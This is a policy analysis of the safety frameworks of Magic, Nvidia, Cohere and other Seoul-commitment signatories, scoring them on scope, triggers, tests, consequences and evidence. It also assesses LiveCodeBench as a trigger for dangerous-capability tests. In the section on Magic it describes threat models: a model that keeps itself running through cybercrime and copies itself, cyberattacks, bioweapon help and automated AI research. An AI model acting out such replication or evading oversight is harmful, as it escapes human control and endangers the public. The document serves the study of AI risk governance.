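# Safety frameworks of Nvidia, Cohere, Magic and other smaller Western signatories

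## What the Seoul commitments ask, and five checks for judging a framework

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about the most serious risks of advanced AI. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. Every signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how the company will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its models.

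The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which compete to build the world's most capable models, as well as Cohere, IBM and Inflection. Nvidia and Magic joined the following February. These five Western firms are only partly in that competition, or hope to join it later. Much more than OpenAI, they raise the question of what promises about the most advanced models require of a company that may not have one.

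### Signatories, deadline and legal force

The sixteen companies promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Three days before it opened, the UK government added four signatories to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that they were Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. Several signatories missed the deadline. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a running list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and an early version includes Nvidia and Inflection among the signatories without a framework. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

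The commitments carry no penalty for breaking them. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the government's press release but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers had agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give that access. Computer Weekly recounted this in *AI Seoul Summit* and asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary promises were enough. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". At the later Paris summit, speakers stressed the benefits of AI rather than its risks, according to Wilhelm (2025) in *AI Policy Corner*, who thought this left the future of the commitments open.

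California's Senate Bill 53 has since turned some of the same demands into law. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it and describe their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for measurable risk tiers from its signatories. For a small developer not covered by these rules, the Seoul text is probably still the main public promise it can be held to.

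### The eight commitments

The text groups eight commitments, numbered I to VIII, under three outcomes. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, holds a full copy titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Five of the eight commitments concern managing risk. A company assesses the risks of its frontier models across their whole life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training (I). It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated (II). It explains how it will keep risks within those thresholds, such as by changing how the model behaves or securing its unreleased weights, which are its trained parameters (III). It sets out what it will do if a model meets or exceeds a threshold (IV), and it keeps investing in its ability to do all this (V). Under the accountability outcome, the company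 follows these five commitments and assigns named roles and sufficient resources to the work (VI). Under the transparency outcome, it reports publicly on how it carries out the rest (VII) and explains what part, if any, governments, academics, civil society and the public play in assessing its risks and its framework (VIII).

The commitments mainly concern thresholds and what follows when a model crosses one. Commitment II requires a company to set thresholds, explain how it chose them, take input from trusted actors (including its home government, where appropriate) and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. The company also has to monitor how close a model is to crossing a threshold. A note at the end of the text adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which rules out thresholds too vague to check.

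The same note leaves the kind of threshold open. Most companies have chosen a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which they judge a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's, in the version METR quotes, is met when a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast this with a risk threshold, which states directly how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might say that a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals using it to cause a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled, which makes sense because harm is what ultimately matters. But a test shows only what a model can do, so a company cannot use it to determine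 the probability of an attack, which also depends on who gets hold of the model and what defences they face.

Companies tend to use two thresholds in sequence, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body. The first, an "enabling capability threshold", identifies an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the company released the model without further safeguards. The second, an "acceptable training or deployment threshold", determines whether training or deployment may go ahead.

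Commitment IV covers that decision and contains the strongest promise in the document. A company may develop and deploy a model further only if it judges that the residual risk, which remains after safeguards, would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can bring the risk below the thresholds. The promise is weaker than it sounds because the company makes the judgement itself, against thresholds it has also chosen. If a company sets no thresholds under commitment II, it also has no limit to exceed under commitment IV.

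The text also doesn't define a severe risk. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that ministers from 27 countries and the EU gave examples at the end of the same summit: a model that helps malicious actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, or one that evades human oversight. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said in the government's press release that the most pressing concerns included misinformation and disinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop. A company could base a framework on either list and claim to have met the commitments. But the ministers' list seems the better guide to what "severe" means, because only that list fits comfortably with a promise to abandon a model altogether.

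### Which models count as frontier AI

The commitments explicitly apply only to frontier models. A general-purpose model or system counts as frontier AI if it is highly capable, can handle many different kinds of task, and has abilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models.

The definition is relative, so the bar rises whenever a competitor releases a better model. It includes no benchmark score or figure for training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and no one is assigned to decide which models qualify. A company that stays just behind the leaders could improve its models for years without ever having a frontier model in this sense, even after those models had surpassed all the frontier models that existed when the companies signed. Nvidia's definition is even narrower.

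A signatory without a frontier model should still publish a safety framework, on the more sensible reading of the commitments. Read literally, they give such a company very little to do, because commitments I to IV have nothing to apply to. But the promise to publish a framework is in the opening paragraph, with no exemption for companies that trail, and the UK government announced that the companies would "each publish safety frameworks". A company that is behind today also needs some way of noticing that it has caught up.

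Such a document is not hard to write. METR has drafted an example policy for developers behind the frontier, though it does not recommend the policy as it stands. The policy's "Pre-Frontier Measures" take effect immediately and consist largely of low-cost evaluations. They suffice only while the company's models stay below a "General Capability Threshold", the level of overall ability below which a model counts as behind the frontier. Once a model reaches that threshold, "Frontier Measures" apply, with more thorough evaluations and safeguards that depend on the dangerous abilities the company finds.

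### The five firms

Nvidia is the dominant designer of the chips used to train and run AI. It also releases Nemotron, a family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without Nvidia's involvement. Nvidia's explainer *What Are Frontier Models?* presents Nemotron as a complement to frontier models that helps balance accuracy, speed and cost, not as a frontier model itself.

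Cohere, a Toronto company, makes no consumer chatbot. It sells language models to businesses and governments for private deployment, meaning that the model runs in the customer's own cloud account or data centre (BetaKit, *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls*, 2026). Its open-weight model Command A+, its most powerful at release, scored roughly level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on a composite index of AI ability (cited in The Decoder, *Cohere open-sources its strongest model yet*).

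Magic, a small Californian start-up, wants to build the best model for coding and for automating AI research, and as of September 2026 it had not released the model it was training, according to its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). By Magic's own unverified figures, the model solved 72 percent of a private set of competition mathematics problems after brief further training, compared with 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 27 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

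IBM sells software, consulting and mainframe computers to large organisations, and develops the Granite family of open-weight models for business use. Most Granite models are small, and IBM has promoted them more for their cost and reliability than for matching the leading models.

Inflection made the chatbot Pi, then turned to business customers after Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit. The company said its Inflection-2.5 model, also from March 2024, performed close to OpenAI's GPT-4, a level that frontier models have long since surpassed.

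A firm can also describe its distance from the frontier differently to different audiences. When Cohere (2026) announced in October that it was raising up to 7 billion Canadian dollars, its chief financial officer said that part of the money would pay for the computing needed to train "frontier-level enterprise models". One of its co-founders had told BetaKit that Cohere had spent "orders of magnitude less" on training than some competitors. Both statements may well be true, but a company that describes its models to investors as frontier-level can hardly claim to have no frontier models when it comes to safety testing.

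### Five checks

Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said when the commitments were signed that he expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The text includes no method for judging this. The five checks below are this report's interpretation of the commitments, made to compare these firms, and no government or signatory has adopted them.

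| Check | Question to put to a framework | Basis in the commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which of the company's models does it cover? | The definition of frontier AI |
| Trigger | What observable event obliges the company to act? | I and II |
| Test | What does the company measure, and how? | I and II |
| Consequence | What must happen after a bad result? | III and IV |
| Evidence | What can outsiders see? | VII and VIII |

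The first check is scope, because the other answers depend on it. A reader should be able to tell whether the framework covers each model the company has released. If it covers none of them, even a good framework may place no duty on the company. If the company releases open weights or sells private deployments, the reader should also be able to tell whether the framework covers copies that run on other people's machines.

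A trigger is an event that two people looking at the same facts would agree had happened, such as reaching a certain benchmark score, amount of training compute, or date. "When we believe a model may be dangerous" does not qualify, because the company can always say it doesn't believe this. In METR's December 2025 tally, nine of the twelve published frameworks contain capability thresholds, and nine specify when or how often evaluations take place. Cohere's and Nvidia's contain neither.

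The trigger is usually much easier to observe than the test that follows is to carry out. Meeting the commitments at this point requires a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can give serious help with a specified harm, such as a cyberattack. The framework should name the harm, state what result would count as bad, and describe how hard the testers will try to draw out the model's abilities. A model that refuses a dangerous request, or lacks the tools an attacker would give it, can look much less able than it is. Seven of the twelve frameworks include a promise to draw out a model's full ability, but those of Magic, Cohere and Nvidia do not.

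Whether a framework has consequences depends largely on its verbs. A company binds itself by writing that it "will not deploy" a model, but not by writing that it "will consider additional measures". By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment. The three that do not are again those of Magic, Cohere and Nvidia, although Magic's and Nvidia's do set conditions for halting development. The count records only whether such a passage exists. The wording still needs reading, because the passage may be too weak to restrain the company, or the framework may contain a real restraint that the categories miss.

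The commitments let companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. Companies should then share the details with trusted actors such as their home government. A company that says nothing publicly about a particular test has therefore not necessarily breached the commitments. It is still reasonable to expect a model card, the document released with a model that states its intended use, test results and limits, because the signatories separately affirmed that they would publicly report their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. An outsider can compare the model card with the framework and at least ask whether the promised test took place.

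### The checks at work on an invented policy

Suppose that Harrow Lane, an imaginary company that sells a model for drafting contracts, publishes the following:

> This policy covers every general-purpose model we train, including copies that customers run themselves. We will assess a new model before release if it used more than twice the training compute of the last model we assessed. The assessment will look at serious misuse, using appropriate methods. If it raises concerns, our safety committee will consider further safeguards. We will keep the results on file.

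The policy passes the scope check because anyone can tell whether a given Harrow Lane model falls under it, and the answer does not change when a competitor releases a stronger model.

It also passes the trigger check, because the company knows its training compute and cannot easily argue about it. However, a company with a much more efficient training recipe could build a far more capable model without doubling its compute. Magic, for example, claims a recipe more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading open-weight models. That would be a reason to add a second trigger based on ability, though the existing one is still clear.

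Harrow Lane fails this check because "serious misuse" could mean fraud or nerve gas, and "appropriate methods" could mean an afternoon of typing questions. It would pass if it committed to testing whether the model, with the tools a real attacker would have, can break into a defined set of practice networks, and said how many break-ins would be too many.

The policy also fails the check on consequence. The committee has to consider safeguards but doesn't have to adopt any. Harrow Lane could follow its policy fully, learn that the model is good at breaking into networks, and release it the same day. To pass, the policy would have to require the company to hold the model back until a repeat of the test, with safeguards in place, came out below the limit.

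Unpublished results fail the check on evidence. The exception for sensitive information might justify keeping the attack methods secret, but it would hardly cover the fact that a test took place or how the model performed. Harrow Lane could publish both in two lines of its model card.

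## What Magic promised, and in what order

Magic's framework depends on a single threshold, a score of 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. If a model Magic has trained scores above that, the company must have tests for dangerous abilities ready or stop developing models until it does. Magic published this promise in 2024 as its AGI Readiness Policy, before it signed the Seoul commitments. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

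### A small company with a large aim

Eric Steinberger started Magic in 2022, after concluding that AGI was closer than he had thought. He wanted to automate the software engineering needed to build it, according to *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic's Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, a podcast page from Sequoia Capital, which invested in the company. *Magic*, a profile from CapitalG, another investor, describes the firm as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. That purpose is to build superhuman AGI and deploy it safely.

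In August 2024 Magic had 23 employees and 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and had raised $515 million, according to its *100M Token Context Windows* (2024). It planned to grow to tens of thousands of newer chips. Headcount is therefore a poor guide to what the company might build, though it does affect how well the company can test and guard a model.

Magic specialised in models that can take in a great deal of text at once. LTM-2-mini, which it announced in that post, could work with 100 million tokens (fragments of text), or roughly ten million lines of code. The idea was that a model would write better software if it could first read all of a customer's code and documentation. A separate prototype built a calculator with an unfamiliar toolkit and added a password-strength meter to an open-source program, but Magic admitted that the prototype's coding was not yet good enough and that it was several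 orders of magnitude smaller than frontier models. Magic was already training a larger model.

A company in this position had little need for a safety policy in 2024, so Magic probably wrote one because of what it expected to build. In the same post, it argued that sufficiently advanced AI deserves the same sensitivity as the nuclear industry, and advertised for a Head of Security. If a company thinks its models will automate AI research, it makes sense to write the rules before those models exist. The policy also requires little at first, because almost nothing in it takes effect until a model gets much better at coding.

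### What happens when a model passes 50 percent

METR quotes the policy at length in its December 2025 comparison of frameworks. In order, the procedure is:

1. Magic's engineers measure its models on LiveCodeBench and on private coding benchmarks, which have thresholds of their own.
2. If a model exceeds 50 percent on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous capability evaluations and planned safeguards to the policy. It must do this before "substantial further model development" or public deployment.
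3. If adequate evaluations are not ready when a model exceeds the benchmark thresholds, Magic halts further model development until they are.
4. Before publicly deploying a model that exceeds "the current frontier of coding performance", Magic evaluates it for dangerous capabilities and makes sure it has sufficient protection in place.
5. If the risk passes a "red-line", Magic adopts safety measures. In the worst case these include delaying or pausing development until it has mitigated or contained the danger.

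Once a model scores 50 percent, Magic must have tests, but it explicitly promises to run them only on models beyond the current frontier. This probably mattered little in 2024, because Magic based the 50 percent mark on that year's benchmark scores. But in June 2026 Microsoft AI (2026) reported that the model MAI-Thinking-1 scored 87.7 percent on a later version of LiveCodeBench. A Magic model that scored 70 percent today would be well past the mark and still behind the frontier. Magic would need a complete set of tests, yet on a literal reading it could release the model without running any. Magic can hardly have intended this, and adding one sentence would rule it out.

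The halting clause is the best part of the policy. Once a model passes the threshold, Magic has to stop development if the tests are missing, so it can't avoid a halt by not testing. Other companies mostly promise to stop after a bad result. Microsoft, for example, will pause if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, which only works if somebody has looked for the risk. OpenAI has a rule comparable to Magic's for its highest capability level, where it halts development until it has specified the safeguards that level requires. Magic's clause also gives it a commercial reason to prepare the tests early, since it would lose development time while it waited for them.

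The clause's weak point is the word "adequate". Magic itself decides whether its evaluations are good enough, and it would be deciding while its chips sat idle and its investors waited. It could adopt an existing multiple-choice test about viruses, declare the biological evaluations ready and resume. Setting a minimum standard or requiring an outside expert's agreement would make the clause much harder to satisfy with weak tests.

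Magic also checks the score late, at the end of a training run, when any dangerous ability is already in the model. Microsoft runs its first, lighter assessment both during the main phase of training and afterwards.

### Four dangers and the levels set for them

Magic names four threat models, or ways a model could lead to severe harm. For each, it describes a level of ability that would require strong safeguards, though it calls these levels "illustrative".

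| Threat model | Level that would require strong safeguards |
|---|---|
| Cyberoffense | An expert attacker's cost of finding previously unknown software flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, falls at least tenfold; someone gains access to a major government's classified information; a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of compute has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure |
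| AI research and development | The model dramatically speeds up the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), or can effectively replace high-level machine learning researchers |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Given its own weights and a prompt to do so, the model can keep itself running through cybercrime and use the proceeds to make any number of copies of itself |
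| Biological weapons assistance | With the model's help, a non-expert can make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert can make a novel biological threat |

The cyberoffense level is unusually concrete. If a team of experts needs $500,000 to find a serious flaw in a web browser, a model reaches the level by letting the same team find one for $50,000. But the result depends on what tools the team has without the model, and Magic doesn't specify them. OpenAI, by contrast, measures the help a model gives to would-be makers of biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. If Magic's testers gave the comparison team today's best AI tools, even a very dangerous model might not cut the cost tenfold, because rival models would already have lowered it. If they gave the team only 2021 tools, a model could reach the level while adding little to what attackers already have. Either comparison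 is defensible, but Magic should choose one before it sees the results.

The undergraduate example is useful because it specifies a level of skill, a deadline and a budget, which is most of what a tester needs to design an exercise. The exercise would have to use a practice network instead of a real power grid, and somebody would have to decide what counts as a "substantial chance". Still, a security company could plan a realistic test from this one sentence, and most frameworks don't give enough detail for that.

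Magic's level for AI research raises a harder problem, because it describes what the company is trying to build. Sequoia Capital describes Magic's goal as automating AI research and code generation "to solve safe AGI". A model that can replace high-level researchers would be a major commercial success and, under Magic's policy, a severe danger. The company is at least open about this. But the level comes later than its competitors' levels. Anthropic strengthens its safeguards once a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and Microsoft rates a model as high risk if it can complete the vast majority of coding tasks like an expert. A coding company's models would probably reach both points well before they could replace its senior scientists.

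The danger here also comes largely from use inside the company. Magic requires safeguards before it makes a dangerous model available "for wide use", but for its own staff it says only that automated detection of misuse "may" apply. It could therefore use such a model internally to develop a successor without first putting those safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety review before large-scale internal deployment of a model that reaches its thresholds for automated AI research. Magic needs such a rule more than most developers do, because its purpose is to automate AI research.

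### Why security comes last

Magic gives two examples of safeguards for a dangerous model. It would train the model to refuse harmful requests, such as writing code to exploit a security flaw, and it might monitor what the model produces. It acknowledges that these safeguards generally work only while the model is securely in its possession. A thief could retrain a stolen copy to stop refusing, and Magic couldn't monitor what that copy produced.

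For that reason Magic places "particular emphasis" on information security, drawing on recommendations from the research organisation RAND. It promises controls that would make it extremely difficult for criminals, and eventually governments, to steal its weights. It would also restrict which employees can access its code, training systems and model parameters. But it will introduce these measures only "if and when we observe evidence" that its models are proficient in one of the four dangerous areas.

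There is a reasonable case for delaying strong security. It is expensive and slows down research, and both would burden a company of 23 people more than they burden Google. A model that can only just build a calculator also has little value to a thief. METR's example policy for developers behind the frontier likewise defers security measures.

Magic's measures could arrive months after they are needed. For example, Magic could finish training a model in January and find that it scores 60 percent on LiveCodeBench. If the evaluations were not ready, Magic would halt development and might spend three months building them. It could then run them in April and learn in May that the model can break into power networks. The promised security work would begin only then, and might take until October. For those nine months, the dangerous model would have only the protection Magic already had in place.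 The halt would delay the next model but would not make the existing weights any safer. If someone copied them in March, Magic would not learn how dangerous they were until May, and later safeguards could not undo the theft.

Magic could fix this by starting the security work when a model passes 50 percent, without waiting for the dangerous capability results. Microsoft already does something similar. Any model that triggers its first, lighter assessment gets robust baseline security, and deeper testing then determines whether it needs more. Magic would sometimes protect a model that turned out to be harmless, but that seems reasonable because an unnecessary access control can be removed the following week, while a theft is permanent.

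Magic may protect its models better than it has promised to. In 2024 it was looking for someone to lead its security work and said it wanted to be "great at cybersecurity". Its training code needs protection as well as the weights. If Magic's claim of a tenfold gain in training efficiency is even roughly right, a thief who took the code could build strong models with far fewer chips. The promised measures cover code, but they start at the same late point.

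### The five checks

The 50 percent mark applies to Magic's own models whether or not they count as frontier AI, so the company cannot avoid it by staying behind its competitors. This is a clear advantage over the Seoul definition. However, Magic's safeguards are written for models it holds itself, and the policy passages that METR quotes contain no separate arrangement for copies on customers' machines.

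**Trigger.** LiveCodeBench is public and the number is fixed, so Magic passes this check, although outsiders cannot verify its results on private benchmarks. The board of directors may raise the threshold if public evidence shows that models beyond it can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk, but it must first consult external security and AI safety advisers. The ground for a change is sensible because it concerns harm rather than what competitors are doing. But the passages METR quotes do not require Magic to announce the new figure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and justify a material change to their framework within 30 days, and Magic could easily promise the same.

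**Test.** Magic names the harms and gives some idea of what would be too dangerous, but for now it fails this check. It left the tests to be developed later, with expert input, before it deploys frontier coding models. It also doesn't commit to drawing out a model's full ability, which is surprising given its own research. In August 2024 it called inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task, "the next frontier in AI", and imagined customers spending $100 and ten minutes on a single software problem. If extra time helps an honest programmer that much, it will help an attacker too, and a quick test could miss what the model can do with that time.

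Magic writes that it "will halt" development if it lacks tests, and that safeguards "will be required" before wide release of a model its evaluations show to be dangerous. Both commitments are binding. The second looks like a condition on deployment, though METR does not list Magic among the companies that have one. But it is narrower than the Seoul promise, since "wide use" might not include a handful of paying customers. The pause after a red-line result is weaker still, because it is only one of several possible measures and Magic has not said where the lines are.

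**Evidence.** Magic fails this check, although its internal reporting rules are good. Engineers who see that a model has passed the thresholds must immediately tell the company's leadership and its board. An appointed employee must also report to the board every quarter on the latest benchmark scores and on progress in carrying out the policy. These rules make it difficult for an executive to keep bad news from the directors. But the engineering team that builds the models also measures them, only "potentially" with help from external advisers. Everyone who receives the reports is inside the company or on its board, and METR quotes no promise to publish the scores or announce a halt.

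### What Magic has done since

Magic has released very little. According to LLM Reference, a catalogue of AI models, it never offered LTM-2-mini to the public, either as an online service or for customers to run themselves. The catalogue still lists LTM-2-mini as the company's latest model and has no entry for the larger one that was in training in August 2024. Magic said the model it described in September 2026 was also unreleased. Its promises about public deployment have therefore probably never applied.

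The policy seems to have changed little, if at all. METR's March 2025 and December 2025 editions quote the same passage on the four threat models, and no later version of the policy appears to be public. Magic had promised to publish a full set of safeguards by the time it finished implementing the policy. The December edition still quotes that promise in the future tense, with the same two examples, which suggests that Magic had not finished the work.

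Magic's promises about development apply whether or not it releases a model. LiveCodeBench tests programming rather than mathematics, but if the September 2026 model is as good at competition mathematics as Magic claims, it could well score above 50 percent. If it does, Magic should by now have completed its dangerous capability evaluations or stopped developing models. It does not appear to have published any such evaluations or announced a halt.

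This doesn't show that Magic has broken its commitments. It may have finished the tests and kept them private, which the policy seems to allow. Or it may regard the training run as unfinished, in which case the 50 percent mark does not yet apply. Only the company knows when a run has ended, and it could keep improving a model for months before it had to check the score.

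## Whether a coding score is a sound trigger for safety tests

Whether a model has reached Magic's 50 percent threshold could be disputed, because LiveCodeBench is a changing collection of problems and there are several ways to run it. The passages of Magic's policy that METR quotes mention only "50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench", with no version, dates or number of attempts. Under those passages, the company also starts looking for dangers in biology based on a programming score, which is a strange choice.

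### How LiveCodeBench works

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) took its problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, three websites that hold regular programming contests. Each problem describes a task, gives a few example inputs with correct outputs, and requires a program that also works on other inputs. The original collection had 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024. The team left out problems with images or several correct answers, and those probably too hard for even the best models of the time. It used only the beginners' contests from AtCoder.

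The model reads a problem and writes a program in Python. Software then runs the program on hidden tests, about 17 per problem on average. The program counts as correct only if it gives the right output on every test without taking too long. Where a website kept its tests secret, the team used GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, to help generate new ones.

The usual score, pass@1, is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. To reduce the effect of luck, Jain and colleagues collected ten programs for each problem and calculated the share that were correct. A model that solved one problem all ten times, a second five times and a third never would score 50 percent.

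Models learn from web text, which can include old contest problems and their solutions. Every problem is therefore labeled with its contest date, so that testers can leave out any that appeared before a model's training data ends. One DeepSeek model solved about 60 percent of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, just after its training data ended.

This protection no longer works well for new models. In July 2026 the latest public release, release_v6, had 1,055 problems and ran only through April 2025, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. A model trained on data from 2026 could have seen all of them. A company could collect newer contest problems itself, but its score would then be harder for outsiders to check.

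### One model on both sides of the line

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, could fall above or below Magic's threshold depending on the scoring method. Jain and colleagues tested it on the 349 problems dated September 2023 or later. GPT-4o solved 88.3 percent of the easy problems, 33.2 percent of the medium ones and 4.2 percent of the hard ones. They reported an overall score of 41.9 percent, the average of those three figures, which gives the 88 hard problems as much weight as the 136 medium ones. If every problem counted equally, the score would be 45.6 percent.

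They also let models see an error message or a failed test and correct the program once. The table uses their results for each difficulty level, and the last two rows weight those results by the number of problems.

| Scoring method for GPT-4o | One attempt | With one correction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the three levels | 41.9 | 49.1 |
| Every problem counts equally | 45.6 | 53.3 |
| Every problem counts equally, hard ones left out | 59.6 | 68.5 |

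A Magic engineer could honestly report either 41.9 or 53.3 for the same model on the same problems. Allowing several independent attempts at each problem widens the range further. A model that solves a problem one time in three will solve it at least once in three tries about 70 percent of the time.

The date window can also move a model across the threshold. The DeepSeek model scored above 50 percent on the problems from May 2023 and far below it on those from September. Codestral, from the French developer Mistral, fell less sharply, from 36.5 on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3 on later ones. A similar drop would take a model from 55 to about 47.

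Even the word "accuracy" is ambiguous, because LiveCodeBench includes separate exercises in which a model predicts what a program or a test will output. GPT-4o scored 91.0 on one of these when it could reason step by step first. Magic almost certainly meant accuracy at writing code, which is what a LiveCodeBench score usually refers to, but it could say so in a few words.

### From 2024 to 2026

When Magic wrote its policy in 2024, a score of 50 percent was slightly above what the best public models could reach. METR's example policy for developers behind the frontier, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, lists a score of 48.8 for Anthropic's original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on problems from April and May 2024. The website Codesota and the *LiveCodeBench* page of There's An AI For That collect scores for later models, mostly from the developers. The testing company Vals AI reports results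 from its own runs on its *LiveCodeBench* page.

| Date | Model | Score (percent) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (history) | GPT-4o | 41.9 | Jain and colleagues |
| Mid-2024 (history) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.8 | METR |
| Between mid-2024 and May 2025 | *First pass above 50 percent* | | |
| May 2025 (history) | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 73.3 | Codesota |
| September 2025 (history) | GLM 4.6 | 82.8 | There's An AI For That |
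| December 2025 (history) | DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3 | There's An AI For That |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 85.0 | There's An AI For That |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 89.6 | There's An AI For That |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.5 | There's An AI For That |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.5 | Vals AI |

These scores come from different problem sets and settings, so a gap of a few points between two rows means little, but the overall rise is too large for these differences to explain. A model that scores 50 percent today is roughly as good at these problems as the best public models of mid-2024.

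The exact month a public model passed the threshold doesn't matter much, because the early scores were so close to it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 1.2 points short. Jain and colleagues had gathered about 40 problems a month, so a two-month window would hold roughly 80, and solving one more would add about 1.25 points. By the more generous method in the previous table, GPT-4o had already passed.

Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because it considers the test saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Its top three scores are 90.52, 89.78 and 89.48, and the differences are within the 1 to 1.5 points of variation that Jain and colleagues expected from the choice of problems alone. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench* page still lists it as not saturated, which is defensible because even these models fail about one problem in ten, but the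 benchmark is no longer a sound way to decide which leading model is the best programmer.

### Why a lagging company might want one

LiveCodeBench is cheap to run because no person has to judge the answers. Ten attempts at all 1,055 problems, with about 17 tests each, come to roughly 180,000 short program runs. METR suggests a biological test in which people without specialist training carry out safe tasks resembling weapons work, some with the model's help and some without. For that test, the company would have to recruit participants, find experts to design the tasks and probably rent a laboratory. That is a lot for a company of Magic's size to spend on testing a model that may be years behind the leaders.

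There is also a good argument that such a model doesn't need the expensive test. If other companies have thoroughly tested a more capable model and found that it can't help anyone build a weapon, a weaker model probably can't either. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has an explicit rule for this, which METR quotes. G42 presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant benchmarks than an outside model that an evaluation has definitively placed below that threshold. This lets a small firm benefit from tests that only large firms can easily afford.

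The presumption fails if the weaker model has had special training. A model trained on genetic sequences could be dangerous even if it is poor at almost everything else. METR's template therefore doesn't let a developer rely on cheap tests alone for a model it has specially trained on chemical or biological data.

A public score is also hard to dispute once the company has fixed the settings. Old problems in the training data do less harm here than on a leaderboard. They make a model look better than it is, so the company prepares its safety tests too early, which costs money but is safer than preparing them too late. A company that wanted to postpone its tests would choose the newest or hardest problems to lower the score, which is a good reason to fix the window in advance.

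Saturation is not much of a problem for Magic's 50 percent threshold either. The threshold only has to show that a model has reached a certain level, and a ceiling at 93 percent doesn't interfere with that. Once scores are near the ceiling, though, LiveCodeBench can't help a company decide whether to repeat its dangerous capability evaluations. If one model scores 92 and its successor scores 94, the successor may be only slightly better, or it may be able to do a month of unsupervised research.

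### What a coding score misses

A model can fall below a coding threshold and still know a lot of biology. METR gives reference scores for ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures. GPT-4o scored 57.4 percent when testers took its most common answer from 32 attempts, compared with 79 percent for a human expert. Its standard coding score was 41.9, so Magic's trigger would not have required a check for biological dangers. Answering questions is much easier than doing laboratory work, so the ProtocolQA score doesn't show that GPT-4o could have helped someone make a virus. But such a quiz would be a more relevant warning sign than LiveCodeBench and would cost a company no more to run.

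Writing programs and breaking into them are more closely related, but a coding score is an uncertain guide to hacking ability too. Claude 3 Opus scored 32.8 on LiveCodeBench, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8 on a slightly later set of problems. On eyeballvul, a test of finding security flaws in code, Opus scored 14.1 percent and Sonnet 13.1. That difference is small and may be chance, but Sonnet's 16-point lead in contest programming didn't carry over to finding security flaws.

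The benchmark also covers only Python. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extends it to other languages because a Python score doesn't measure how well a model programs in them. For Magic this matters most in cyberoffense, since an attacker has to work in whatever language the target uses.

The largest gap is between solving a contest problem and doing a long piece of work. A contest program may be 50 lines long. Someone who wants to shut down a power network has to explore unfamiliar systems, recover from failed attempts and keep track of a plan for hours or days. *SWE-AGI* (2026) tests something closer to this, though it doesn't involve an attack. It gives an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act repeatedly without help) a specification and a nearly empty project, and the agent has to build the software. Six models attempted the six easy tasks, and most of the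 models solved no more than two. Three of the six models, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, score above 80 percent on LiveCodeBench.

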